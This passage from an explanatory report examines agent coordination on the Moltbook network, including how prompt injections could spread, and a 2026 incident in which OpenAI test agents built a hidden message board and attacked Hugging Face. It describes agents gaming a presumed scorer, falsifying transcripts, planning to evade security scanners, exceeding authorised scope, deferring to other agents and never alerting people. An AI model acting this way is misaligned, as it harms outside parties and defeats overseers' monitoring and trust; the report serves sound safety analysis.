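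The conversations were shallow as well. Ning Li found that 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment, and that agents rarely commented on the posts of agents that had commented on theirs. Four accounts produced about a third of all comments, nearly all of them on one day. When several of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, which suggests a person running a script.

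*The Moltbook Files* (2026) lists studies in which agents proposed governments, economic systems and religions. But *Modeling Emotional Dynamics in Agent-to-Agent Interactions on Moltbook* (2026), summing up earlier research, notes that these structures did not last and that agents did not adapt to one another. *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (2026) examined the 50 most common words in each of 20 Moltbook forums and found no statistically significant persistence in any of them, though its test could have missed a weak effect.

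*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) found that activity on Moltbook followed many of the same statistical patterns as activity on human forums. For example, a small number of posts got most of the attention. This does not contradict the other findings, because a site that shows popular posts to more readers can produce that pattern even if no reader learns anything.

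The largest shared activity was creating cryptocurrency tokens. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* removed such posts, which made up 58% of its raw data, as spam. Li and colleagues take this activity as a sign that agents can coordinate quickly when there is something to gain. But an agent could post for tokens without coordinating with the others, and owners hoping to profit had an obvious reason to tell their agents to do it.

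### Why the threats are weak evidence of intent

Language models learn from huge collections of text that include both Reddit discussions and science fiction about AI. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, was therefore unsurprised by the posts, explaining that an AI agent told to post on Moltbook will write something like a Reddit comment, with the usual tropes about AI. A social network for AI agents is a likely setting for a story about machines plotting together, and a model can write as one of the plotters without sharing the character's aims. Owners can also ask for such a story directly, since, as the blogger Scott Alexander pointed out, they can choose their agents' topics and even the wording.

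A threat is evidence that an agent wants to overthrow people only to the extent that agents who want this are more likely to post threats than agents who don't. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one agent in 1,000 wants to overthrow people, and that such agents have a 2% chance of posting a threat while others have a 1% chance. A threat then raises the probability that its author wants to overthrow people from 0.1% to about 0.2%. The real ratio between the two chances could be lower than two to one, since an agent with a serious plan would have good reason not to announce it on a public website.

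Role-play can still do harm if the agent has the means to act. An agent that plays a rebel and has access to its owner's bank account might act as a rebel would. The role can also outlast a single conversation. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) mentions documented cases in which agents had permission to edit their own SOUL.md files and their personalities drifted, sometimes towards hostility.

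Agents' actions are therefore better evidence than their words. An agent that tried to hide copies of itself or lock its owner out would be much more worrying than one that wrote a manifesto. The large studies of Moltbook analysed posts and comments, which cannot show what agents did on their owners' computers.

### How a harmful instruction could spread

The threats drew the headlines, but security researchers worried more about what the agents were reading. A language model receives its owner's instructions and the text of a web page in much the same form, so it can mistake one for the other. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by planting instructions in text that an AI will read.

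Moltbook was a good place for such attacks because many of its agents had access to their owners' files, passwords and online accounts and regularly read strangers' posts, according to *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook* (Roytburg, 2026). An agent that obeyed a malicious post could expose private data and could spread the instruction to other agents by repeating it in its own posts. The AI critic Gary Marcus called OpenClaw "basically a weaponized aerosol".

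Such an instruction spreads much like a disease. Suppose 200 agents read each copy, and one in 100 obeys it and posts a new copy. Each copy then leads to two more, so the tenth round adds 1,024 copies. If each round takes four hours, ten rounds take less than two days. If only one reader in 400 obeys, each copy leads to half a copy on average, and the instruction soon dies out. Small improvements in agents' resistance can therefore determine whether an attack reaches thousands of computers or hardly any.

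Ning Li cites a Simula Research Laboratory study that found planted instructions in 2.6% of Moltbook's content. At that rate, an agent that read 40 randomly chosen items would have had about a 65% chance of encountering at least one. The figure counts attempts to manipulate agents, and most may have failed. But the finding that agents' writing hardly changed after they interacted is weak evidence of that, because an agent can send off a password and go on writing about the same topics.

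The open database contained the login tokens of every agent, so an attacker could have posted under the name of a popular account. It also held 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which included passwords for outside services. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* warns that weak identity checks like these allow impersonation on a large scale.

An attack of this kind would be a coordination risk because the harm would come from agents passing text to one another, even if none of them wanted power. It could also give many agents a common aim, set by the attacker rather than their owners. The attacker might be a person with ordinary criminal motives.

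### Moltbook and the five steps

Moltbook provides clear evidence of contact, the first step of the five-step argument. Agents with different owners and models could read and answer one another in public, and some also exchanged private messages. Evidence for a common aim is much weaker, because the agents barely influenced one another and people may have written or prompted the most hostile posts. The studies also do not show a group of agents doing something that one agent could not have done alone. The OpenAI agents that organised on a hidden message board did so later that year.

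People could read almost everything on the site but could not tell which posts came from AI, which weakened their oversight. They could still shut the site down, and during the outage every agent lost access at once. Many agents had already stopped posting on their own before then. Of the 629 agents that Ning Li first classified as autonomous, 474 posted nothing more in the later part of the study, perhaps because their owners had lost interest.

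In February, Moltbook began asking accounts to solve a lobster-themed maths puzzle in garbled text, which an AI can read much faster than a person can. People could get around this by giving the puzzle to an AI. On 10 March, Meta announced that it was buying the site, and Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026) reported that the team would join Meta's Superintelligence Labs.

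Moltbook was still running in late 2026. The October version of De Marzo, Marin and Garcia's study covers more than 4 million posts by about 185,000 active agents. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* had counted 175,036 agents by the end of March. If the two studies counted agents in similar ways, few new agents began posting after the first two months.

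## The OpenAI agents that organised on a hidden message board

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents found one another in an environment that OpenAI had built to keep them apart. They divided up work, took assignments from one another and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on the model-hosting company Hugging Face. By contrast, agents on Moltbook barely influenced one another, although its founder built it so that they could talk.

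The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well AI models can exploit flaws in software. Each task gives the agent a target program and one of its flaws, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. OpenAI ran each agent in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no direct internet access. But the agents all fetched the software packages they needed from the same store inside the company.

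Many of the tasks were impossible, though nobody had intended this. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of the targets cannot be attacked through the specified flaw. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model. Agents given these tasks were the most likely to look for another way to pass, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among the 198.

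Two reports on the incident appeared on 26 August, one by OpenAI and one by Wijk and colleagues for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI's report, unlike METR's, quotes essentially none of the agents' reasoning. Most of what outsiders know about how the agents organised therefore comes from Wijk and colleagues, while OpenAI is the main source for events before 7 July and after 13 July. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, called the incident "a major warning shot" on her blog, Planned Obsolescence.

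### Warnings before July

Agents had been leaving one another notes since the spring. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file it could not reach, so it left a note in the package store asking other agents to upload the file. The next day, other agents began finding such notes and added their own, and the notes grew into a message board. The agents could do this with the access OpenAI had given them for fetching software.

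| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves the first note asking for help |
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, but staff let the run continue |
| 4 July | Heavy traffic from agents knocks the package store offline |
| 6 July | OpenAI switches to a fresh copy of the store, without the old messages |
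| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents set up new message boards |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |
| 19 July | A second alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack |

The alert of 27 June could have ended the episode. Staff traced the suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that its agents were using the store as a message board, but the people on call advised against stopping the run, saying there was no need. When the store failed a week later, engineers discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response still did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

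Some employees had therefore seen the board at least twice before July, and the agents had not hidden it from them. Oversight failed at this early stage because the company did not act on the evidence it had.

Replacing the store also tested, unintentionally, whether cutting the channel would stop the joint behaviour. OpenAI's engineers erased the messages and restricted what agents could do in the store. The first of the new runs that Wijk and colleagues studied began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and by 17:00 UTC the next day agents were exchanging messages again. The agents were still inclined to make a message board after the first was removed, and OpenAI traces this inclination partly to their training.

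### A plea for help

An agent that later named itself PHASEONE10841, after its task, started the main board. After hours of work, it had figured out that the task was impossible because the target program threw away whatever the flaw produced. It had also noticed that many other agents were using the store, and it reasoned that some might have the same task or a related one. At about 23:00 on 8 July, it created a folder in the store whose name was a request for ideas.

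Some agents had started a different board about six hours earlier, but the new one soon overtook it. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and after six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. One agent wrote "OH MY GOD!" in its reasoning when it found the board. PHASEONE10841 does not seem to have realised what it had started, since it concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time.

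The messages were so compressed that people struggle to read them, but new agents often seemed to understand them immediately. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this was because the agents were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. About 95% of the agents were instances of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test.

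OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 that used the board were no more than about 6% of them. The others may never have come across it, or may have had tasks they could solve. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join if they had harder tasks or more time to reason.

### The mistake that kept the agents working

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents solved the board's original problem within four hours, by discovering how to produce the correct flag for any task without exploiting the target. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks.

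They held back because they had concluded from ExploitGym's published paper that an automated scorer would read the transcripts of their work and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI had not set up such a check. Agents that had seen the flag called themselves "poisoned", since they expected the scorer to find the evidence in their transcripts. They sometimes warned newcomers not to look at the flag.

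The agents therefore set out to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could make a cheat look like an honest solution. Most of the organisation that followed served this aim. Some agents also falsified small parts of their transcripts, the records of their own actions. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents' written reasoning about this tampering concerned the automated scorer, not people.

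The false belief spread on the board along with the advice, and hundreds of agents spent days on a problem they did not have. A single agent with the same belief might have wasted only one run. No agent could easily correct the belief, because each agent's run ended when it submitted its answer and it never saw its score.

### A successor with more time

About ten hours after the first message, another agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841. It took the name PHASEONE[big], in which "[big]" replaces a part that OpenAI withheld. It introduced itself, said it had a much larger budget and so could work much longer before its run ended, and asked for PHASEONE10841's notes. PHASEONE10841 decided that the new agent could take over the research and sent it a file describing what agents on the board had found and what the others were working on. The file included the mistaken claim that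 the scorer was strict.

PHASEONE[big] soon decided to delegate. It divided the search for a convincing cheat into three projects: replacing the target program with an easier one, altering the records of what the agents had done, and interfering with the scoring. Some agents were already working on these ideas, and PHASEONE[big] complained of too much duplicated effort. It sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents, and many of those agents passed parts of the work on to others.

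In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work that originated with PHASEONE[big]. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%. PHASEONE[big] sent roughly 20% of all assignments on 9 July but only about 5% by 11 July, as its own activity declined and other coordinators became more active. It was an influential organiser, but it could not force other agents to obey because it had no way to punish those that ignored it.

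Excluding files, only 5% of the messages that investigators could classify were explicit management, such as assignments, plans and holds. Another 53% shared information or ideas, 27% were questions or requests, and 10% reported results. The remaining 4% or so came from automatic logs. The investigators sorted messages mainly by how they began, so they may have missed instructions inside messages of other kinds.

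### Volunteers

Some experiments required an agent willing to lose its own task. PHASEONE[big] often appointed a long-running agent as a recruiter, which looked for agents near the end of their budgets and persuaded them to volunteer.

One project relied on volunteers to find out what happened after an agent submitted its answer. An agent called 49903 proposed that agents about to submit arrange for information about the scoring to reach the board after they were gone. This could spoil the volunteer's submission and could help only the other agents. Several agents tried it, and some set off false alarms and apologised to the board. The project then faded until PHASEONE[big] revived it and put a series of agents in charge.

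On 11 July, a volunteer, with technical help from about half a dozen others, sent back the first part of the command that ran the scorer. Agent 49903, by contrast, had cancelled a more ambitious version of the experiment when its own run was ending, because it estimated that the experiment had a greater than 10% chance of ruining its submission and little chance of helping.

Other volunteers disappeared. Early on 9 July, an agent reported that its computing environment had crashed and reverted to an earlier state. Others wanted to learn how to trigger this, and one urged an agent called 53927 to try something that might permanently end its run. 53927 agreed, announced its plan and never posted again. Within about ten minutes, other agents had declared the loss permanent and told everyone not to repeat the test.

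Some volunteers had to be persuaded to take part. An agent called KAM1196A promised to run an experiment that would probably make it fail its task, then tried to postpone it by two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its word, arguing that KAM1196A was already "poisoned" and that the results could save hundreds of others. KAM1196A's reasoning suggests that it gave in, though Wijk and colleagues did not confirm that it ran the experiment.

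These volunteers provide some of the best evidence for joint capability, the third step of the five-step argument. An agent cannot observe what happens after its run ends, but another agent can. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even in a very long run. They did not test this by giving one agent the same total computing time. They also note that some of the coordination may have distracted the agents, which had not found a general way past their imagined scorer by 13 July.

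### Mailboxes, holds and signatures

The board became harder to use as it grew. By the evening of 9 July, listing its contents produced 14 megabytes of text. One agent created a mailbox, a folder where others could leave it messages, but none did. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and told others how to use its mailbox. Other agents copied the idea, and one of them eventually had 124 entries in its own mailbox.

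Agents also needed rules for things they shared. They used a "hold" to ask others to leave something alone and a "veto" to block a proposed action. An "owner" was the agent responsible for a file or project. The rules sometimes worked well. One team had built a replacement for a target program and made one agent its owner. When the program vanished and the owner did not answer, a teammate with a spare copy hesitated, because only the owner had permission to put files there. It looked up how the team had handled a similar case, announced a countdown and, when nobody objected, uploaded the copy. When the owner returned, it thanked the teammate and agreed to leave the file alone.

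Agents sometimes gave up an opportunity when another agent vetoed it. One agent discovered that it could send email from a computer the group had broken into, and considered politely asking the owner of a private dataset for access. It asked on the board for consent. An agent called 38148c vetoed the plan because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped it. Yet 38148c had itself found the logins that made the attack possible.

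At other times the rules gave no protection. One agent proposed a higher-stakes action and said it would go ahead unless another agent vetoed it. It waited only about 40 seconds, received no veto, and proceeded. Agents took much longer than that to read the board and think about a reply, so their silence did not mean they agreed.

Another agent put a hold on some files and later found that someone had overwritten them, so its next job would have run the wrong program. It suspected that the agent responsible was either reckless or malicious, and rushed to restore the files and post a veto.

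The group could also be confidently wrong. Many agents wanted to know when the next wave of crashes would come. One saw two waves and assumed that more would follow at the same interval. It warned the rest, and some hurried to finish their experiments in time, but no wave came when it had predicted.

The agents adopted their most elaborate rule on the last day that Wijk and colleagues studied. Any agent could post under any name, and early on 13 July one admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and triggered an action. Agents then began digitally signing important messages. Each signing agent publishes a public key and keeps the matching private key secret. Others can use the public key to check that a message's signer holds the private key.

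By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. Agents could use the signatures only to confirm that two messages came from the same author, because nobody could check who had first claimed a name. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

Wijk and colleagues note that agents often described their work as though they belonged to a well-run organisation, with teams, deadlines and phases. In practice, they were less consistently organised than that. Still, in under five days, agents with no prior contact and no appointed leader had developed file sharing, mailboxes, delegation and a way to verify authorship.

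### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack grew out of the search for clues about the scorer. On 9 July, PHASEONE10841 noticed that Hugging Face hosted a restricted collection of transcripts from a similar test, and asked the board whether anyone had a login. On 10 July, 38148c found working logins that people had left exposed on the internet. Wijk and colleagues mention two of these logins, while OpenAI counts 14.

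Early on 11 July, 38148c got Hugging Face's servers to reveal private information, and another agent repeated this and posted it to the board. Hundreds of agents switched to the attack. By about 16:00, an agent called JAN183411 had run its own commands on a Hugging Face server. It became one of the attack's main coordinators, assigning other agents to separate parts of the work.

Wijk and colleagues count 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started. More than 90% of them, at least 480 agents, joined the attack. Roughly 700 agents attacked in total, so some came from outside this group. Agents that reached the board during the attack joined in very quickly. By the afternoon, about 60% of the messages and files concerned Hugging Face.

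The 90% applies to agents that had already chosen to use a forbidden message board, usually to cheat, so it does not mean that nine in ten of OpenAI's agents would attack a company given the chance. Some of the 90% may have taken part only briefly. But these agents had many different tasks, and most had been working on other projects that morning.

In under 13 hours, the attackers went from running commands on one server to having administrator-level control over several groups of machines. OpenAI found that they had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of its code. They also changed one private collection and proposed another change to it that never took effect.

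OpenAI's report emphasises that the agents in the attack wanted to steal solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues had AI systems analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and found that 97 were interested in the scorer. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60%, while about 30% mainly wanted to find solutions or other agents' transcripts. Many agents already believed that their tasks had no solution, which fits an interest in the scorer better than an attempt to steal solutions. Both reports say the agents wanted to pass a test, and neither found that they sought power over people.

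The attack got the agents little of what they wanted. PHASEONE[big] hoped that Hugging Face's computers might also run part of the test, which would have let the group replace the targets. It assigned agents to look for a connection, but they found none.

No agent reported any of this to a person. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent even considered doing so. If each of the 1,200 agents on the board had independently had a 0.25% chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report would have been about 95%. But the agents were not independent. Nearly all ran on one model, they read the same messages, and some saw no way to reach a person. Drexler's critics would expect this silence from copies, but it is weak evidence of how a group of unrelated models with opposed tasks would behave.

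### Who stopped the agents

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators' AI analysis had identified as the attack's main coordinators. Nobody has explained why. The agents had not been discussing when their budgets would run out, so Wijk and colleagues think that some outside process probably ended their runs. OpenAI did not discover the attack until eight days later, so it cannot have stopped the agents in response to the attack.

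Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. One agent that lost access assumed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait. Another posted on the board that its login no longer worked.

On 13 July, agents inside OpenAI again took administrator control of the package store. Six days later, agents running a different research model found material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain that control. A later group of agents also rediscovered the message board and began signing messages. Stopping the earlier agents was not enough to end the activity, because later agents could still find and use their notes.

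OpenAI's security tool raised its second alert at 12:03 on 19 July, ten and a half days after PHASEONE10841's plea for help. The alert concerned activity against OpenAI's own systems, and staff did not yet connect it with Hugging Face. They began stopping the runs at 17:37. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, such as keys to other systems, and created a new administrator account.

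Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face logins among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those logins while responding to the attack, and the companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident.

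OpenAI then disabled 311 parts of the store that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. It reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the research model and closely related models. On 29 July, it shut down another version it had missed.

The incident is therefore strong evidence for the fourth step, failure of oversight, and weak evidence for the fifth. The agents kept running for days without OpenAI noticing, and another company saw the attack first. But once OpenAI's staff acted, they could stop the runs, delete the accounts and rebuild the systems. OpenAI reports no agent that survived outside its control.

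OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced, in which AI systems check agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company made this assessment afterwards, when it knew what to look for. An earlier alert would also have helped only if staff had responded better than they did on 27 June, when they saw the message board and let the agents continue.

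### What the investigators could check

OpenAI decided what the outside investigation would cover. Wijk and colleagues agreed to answer seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all of their data came from the last week of that period. They did not examine the events of 19 July, how training had produced the behaviour, or the alert of 27 June as a test of OpenAI's procedures. They also could not ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They could not run experiments on the research model because it was no longer available.

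The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. On the first two, they worked with about 285 transcripts, which contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. Their understanding was so incomplete that they thought "PHASEONE" was the name of a project stage. They didn't learn that it referred to an agent until the third visit, when they had about 1,300 transcripts.

The final collection was close to complete. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for their authors. For 93 of the messages, they found the exact action that produced each one, and for another six they found a likely author. The agents also communicated in other places, but OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the messages exchanged through the store. The counts of messages and participants are therefore among the more reliable findings.

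OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public. It allowed the investigators to quote only 30 passages of the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased many others. It also withheld details such as the size of the agents' budgets. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also admit considering whether a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, but they stand by their conclusions.

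The transcripts were too long for three people to read. Many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The investigators gave most of the analysis to instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that had supplied about 5% of the agents in the incident. These instances wrote more than a thousand pages, and the investigators could check only a small part of them. One instance overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

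Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. One agent described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as routine diagnostics, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this description was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues warn that the stories Sol selected may make the agents look more honest and better coordinated than they were. The accounts of handovers, vetoes and volunteers depend more on Sol's judgment than the counts do.

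Drexler would have advised giving this job to a different kind of system with no reason to side with the agents. Sol had the same developer as the research model, and some instances of Sol had joined the attack. The investigators did not catch Sol lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had lied.

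## Why the agents cooperated, and whether it has happened again

OpenAI's engineers erased the agents' first message board on 6 July, and by the evening of 8 July agents had built two more. Erasing the messages could not remove what the agents' model had already learned. According to OpenAI, the research model behind most of the agents had been in training while the first board existed. During that training it had also picked up habits of cheating, exploring systems outside its task and contacting other agents. OpenAI attributes the July attack to a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their assigned goal.

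### Impossible tasks and rewarded cheating

The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of the July test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

OpenAI had unintentionally set impossible tasks during training too. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive but had no internet access. After a long search for a solution, it tried to trick the company's package store into fetching the files. The attempt failed but left a file in the store. Four days later, an agent with a similar problem left the first note asking others for help.

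Impossible tasks can teach a model to cheat because reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. Suppose that on an ordinary task, honest work succeeds 80% of the time and cheating succeeds 90% of the time, an advantage of 10 percentage points. On an impossible task, honest work never succeeds, so the same cheat has an advantage of 90 points. In this simplified picture, one impossible task encourages cheating about as much as nine ordinary ones.

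OpenAI found examples when it reviewed its training records. One agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not see. It found a way to write files to where the original was stored, used this to access the original, and copied it exactly. Another had to publish a post on a practice social media site with a particular "updated" time, which the site did not let it set. The agent found that its browser had administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine, and changed the time. Both agents received a reward.

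The second agent did what its instructions literally asked, and a user might have been pleased with the result. OpenAI acknowledges that people often want an agent to find shortcuts, which makes it difficult to decide what training should punish. Both cheating and this kind of exploration became more common during the training that led to the July model.

OpenAI had also trained the model to keep working on hard problems. In the July test, OpenAI gave some agents far more room to reason than its customers get. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more often they turned to forbidden methods. Longer runs also gave them more time to come across the message board. Both effects would make long-running agents more likely to join, so their higher rate of joining does not show how much persistence contributed.

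### From an approved tool to improvised channels

OpenAI trains its leading models to delegate work to subagents through an official collaboration tool. OpenAI believes that some models learned from this that working with other agents is beneficial, and so also did it where the tool was switched off.

The improvised channels often began by accident. An agent would save a note in a shared system, either as a reminder to itself or to see how the system worked. Another agent would find the note, realise that other agents were present and start using the system to communicate. Training then reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but testing it directly would require training two otherwise similar models, one with the collaboration tool and one without, and comparing how often they improvise channels.

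Agents can sometimes send messages even if they only have permission to read. To open a web page, an agent sends the page's address to a server. It can invent an address that contains a message, such as its answer to question 12 and a request for the answer to question 19. If the server keeps a public list of the addresses that visitors request, other agents can read the message there. OpenAI invented a similar example to illustrate what it saw in training.

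In one training run that contributed to the July model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, while serious cases, such as sharing data that agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply. For example, if 100 of every 100,000 runs involve unauthorised messages and the serious share grows from 1% to 20%, serious cases rise from 1 to 20 while the total remains at 100. A company that counted only the total number of incidents would miss the change. The finding comes from a single run, so other models may develop differently.

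OpenAI does not consider communication between agents a problem in itself, because it lets them divide work and finish sooner. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told Fortune (2026) that he was "not so surprised" by the July collusion, since agent collaboration is a trend in the industry. Hugging Face has spaces where people can add their agents to a group that coordinates through a shared message board.

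Approved channels make oversight easier because a company can keep a record of them and switch them off. But if OpenAI is right about the cause, training agents to use approved channels also makes the agents more likely to create unapproved ones. Companies would then have to teach agents when not to cooperate, as well as how to cooperate.

### Whether product settings would have prevented the attack

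The July test lacked the standing instructions and software that OpenAI adds to a model in its products. After the incident, the company ran what it describes as preliminary experiments in ExploitGym. It found that its product settings can reduce models' tendency to compromise systems outside their task more than 100-fold. OpenAI attributes the drop to the ChatGPT settings in one part of its report and to those of Codex, its coding agent, in another.

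Even if agents compromise systems 100 times less often under product settings than under test settings, a company that runs thousands of them may not be protected. If the rate falls from 1% to 0.01%, the expected number of agents that compromise a system, out of 10,000, falls from 100 to 1, but the chance that at least one does is still about 63%. A single agent could do a lot to start an attack. In July, one agent found working Hugging Face logins and posted them for the others.

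OpenAI also tested "auto-review", in which a second model checks risky actions before an agent takes them. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs OpenAI examined. Auto-review is probably more useful against groups of agents, because it can also block agents that are following another agent's instructions. OpenAI's customers already had access to these protections, but the attack came from a research system without them. Companies will still sometimes want to test models with their safeguards off.

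### What the agents hoped to gain

Wijk and colleagues had AI systems analyse the reasoning of 100 agents. Learning about the scorer was a motive for nearly all of the agents, but most had other motives too.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Getting shared computers or logins | 66 |
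| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Following an assignment or taking a share of the work | 25 |
| Resetting a target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most agents evidently expected the attack to help them pass the test. Many had no clear idea how it would help and just hoped to find something interesting. JAN183411, the agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, reasoned that old logs might contain something new even if every earlier attempt had failed, and that it could "help broader ecosystem". The investigators did not have time to check the AI systems' classifications in detail, so small differences between the rows mean little.

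The agents' behaviour suggests that helpfulness mattered more than the last row of the table implies. Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of agents selfishly using what they found on the board while contributing nothing. Agents usually shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and several passed on their knowledge as their runs were ending. One thought that keeping a vulnerability to itself might be unfair to agents with deadlines, although it noted that its task did not tell agents to help one another and that the board was risky.

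Some cooperation was closer to trade. One agent offered to keep a replacement ready for another's target program if the second did the same for it, and the second agreed. But a volunteer that ruined its own submission could not expect anything in return, because its run was over.

The agents also cooperated partly out of deference. KAM1196A, the agent that tried to postpone a risky experiment, reasoned at one point, "We should obey collective." Wijk and colleagues suggest that agents may have mistaken requests on the board for instructions. An OpenAI researcher told them that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in some situations, but the investigators could not examine whether this training caused the behaviour.

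The agents' motives affect which remedies would work. If agents cooperated only to pass impossible tasks, removing those tasks would remove most of their reason to cooperate. If they obeyed one another out of habit, developers could train them to treat messages from other agents as information rather than orders. A willingness to sacrifice their own results for other agents would be harder to deal with, because it could survive both changes. This willingness is also the strongest evidence from July that the agents shared an aim their overseers had not set, although that aim was only to help other agents pass a test.

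### Why no agent warned a person

None of the agents told a person about the cheating or the attack, and only a handful considered doing so. One agent thought about reporting exposed logins but decided this was not its task. Another recognised a serious security breach at Hugging Face and reasoned, "We can notify? No user." Agents that saw no way to reach a person did not try to find a way.

Some agents raised their concerns on the message board instead. One called for urgent containment there after seeing a private key in some logs. It apparently recognised the danger, but it appealed to the group that had probably caused the problem.

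None of the 1,200 agents reported. If they had acted independently, this would put their reporting rate below about 0.25%, with 95% confidence. At that rate, r, the chance that none would report, (1 − r)¹²⁰⁰, is about 5%. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts this limit at about 3/n when an event never occurs in n cases, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

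But agents with the same weights tend to make the same choices, and these agents also read the same board. A standard rough correction replaces n with an effective number of independent agents,

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between two agents' decisions. It is 0 if the decisions are unrelated and 1 if the agents always decide alike. Nobody has measured ρ for these agents, but even a small value changes the estimate a great deal.

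| Correlation ρ | Effective number of agents | Upper limit on the reporting rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 | 0.25% |
| 0.01 | About 92 | 3.2% |
| 0.1 | About 10 | 26% |
| 1 | 1 | 95% |

The higher limits mean that the silence of 1,200 similar agents is much weaker evidence than it seems of what the same model would do elsewhere, for example with an obvious way to contact a person. They do not make it likely that many of these agents would have reported the attack, and in that situation none did. Researchers could test how agents act in other situations by planting a fake attack on a message board, giving agents a button for reporting it, and varying the instructions and the models. OpenAI locked away the research model after the incident, so researchers could no longer test it this way, but they could test GPT-5.6 Sol.

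### Whether the agents went "rogue"

Critics such as Tucker, Dignum and Ericson blame poor corporate oversight for the July breach and object to treating it mainly as a failure of the model, although much of the press coverage describes the agents as rogue. The critics have a good case. OpenAI asked the agents to attack software, switched off some safeguards, set impossible tasks and let a run continue after staff had seen the message board. It had also rewarded similar cheating in training. The agents were still trying to pass the test the company had given them.

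The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI worries about agents that knowingly break safety instructions, and the transcripts support this concern. OpenAI told the agents to use only the specified flaw and warned that they would fail if they used another method. Wijk and colleagues checked between 10 and 30 transcripts for signs that agents understood they were doing something unintended. They found many such signs, and they found no case in which an agent concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of its task.

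One agent reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra." Another admitted that the attack was outside the intended scope but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents held back. One recognised the activity as malicious and refused to join. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using logins it had no right to use.

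Agents also often planned how to get past automated security checks. One considered disguising part of a login so that a scanner would not recognise it. The agents rarely reasoned about deceiving people, although some gave malicious files innocent-sounding descriptions that could have misled a human reader.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. A builder might break into a neighbour's shed to borrow a tool because the client's deadline is close. The builder would be working towards the client's aim while knowing that breaking in is forbidden. If the client had ignored earlier break-ins and paid a bonus for finishing on time, the client would share the blame, but the builder would still have known the rule.

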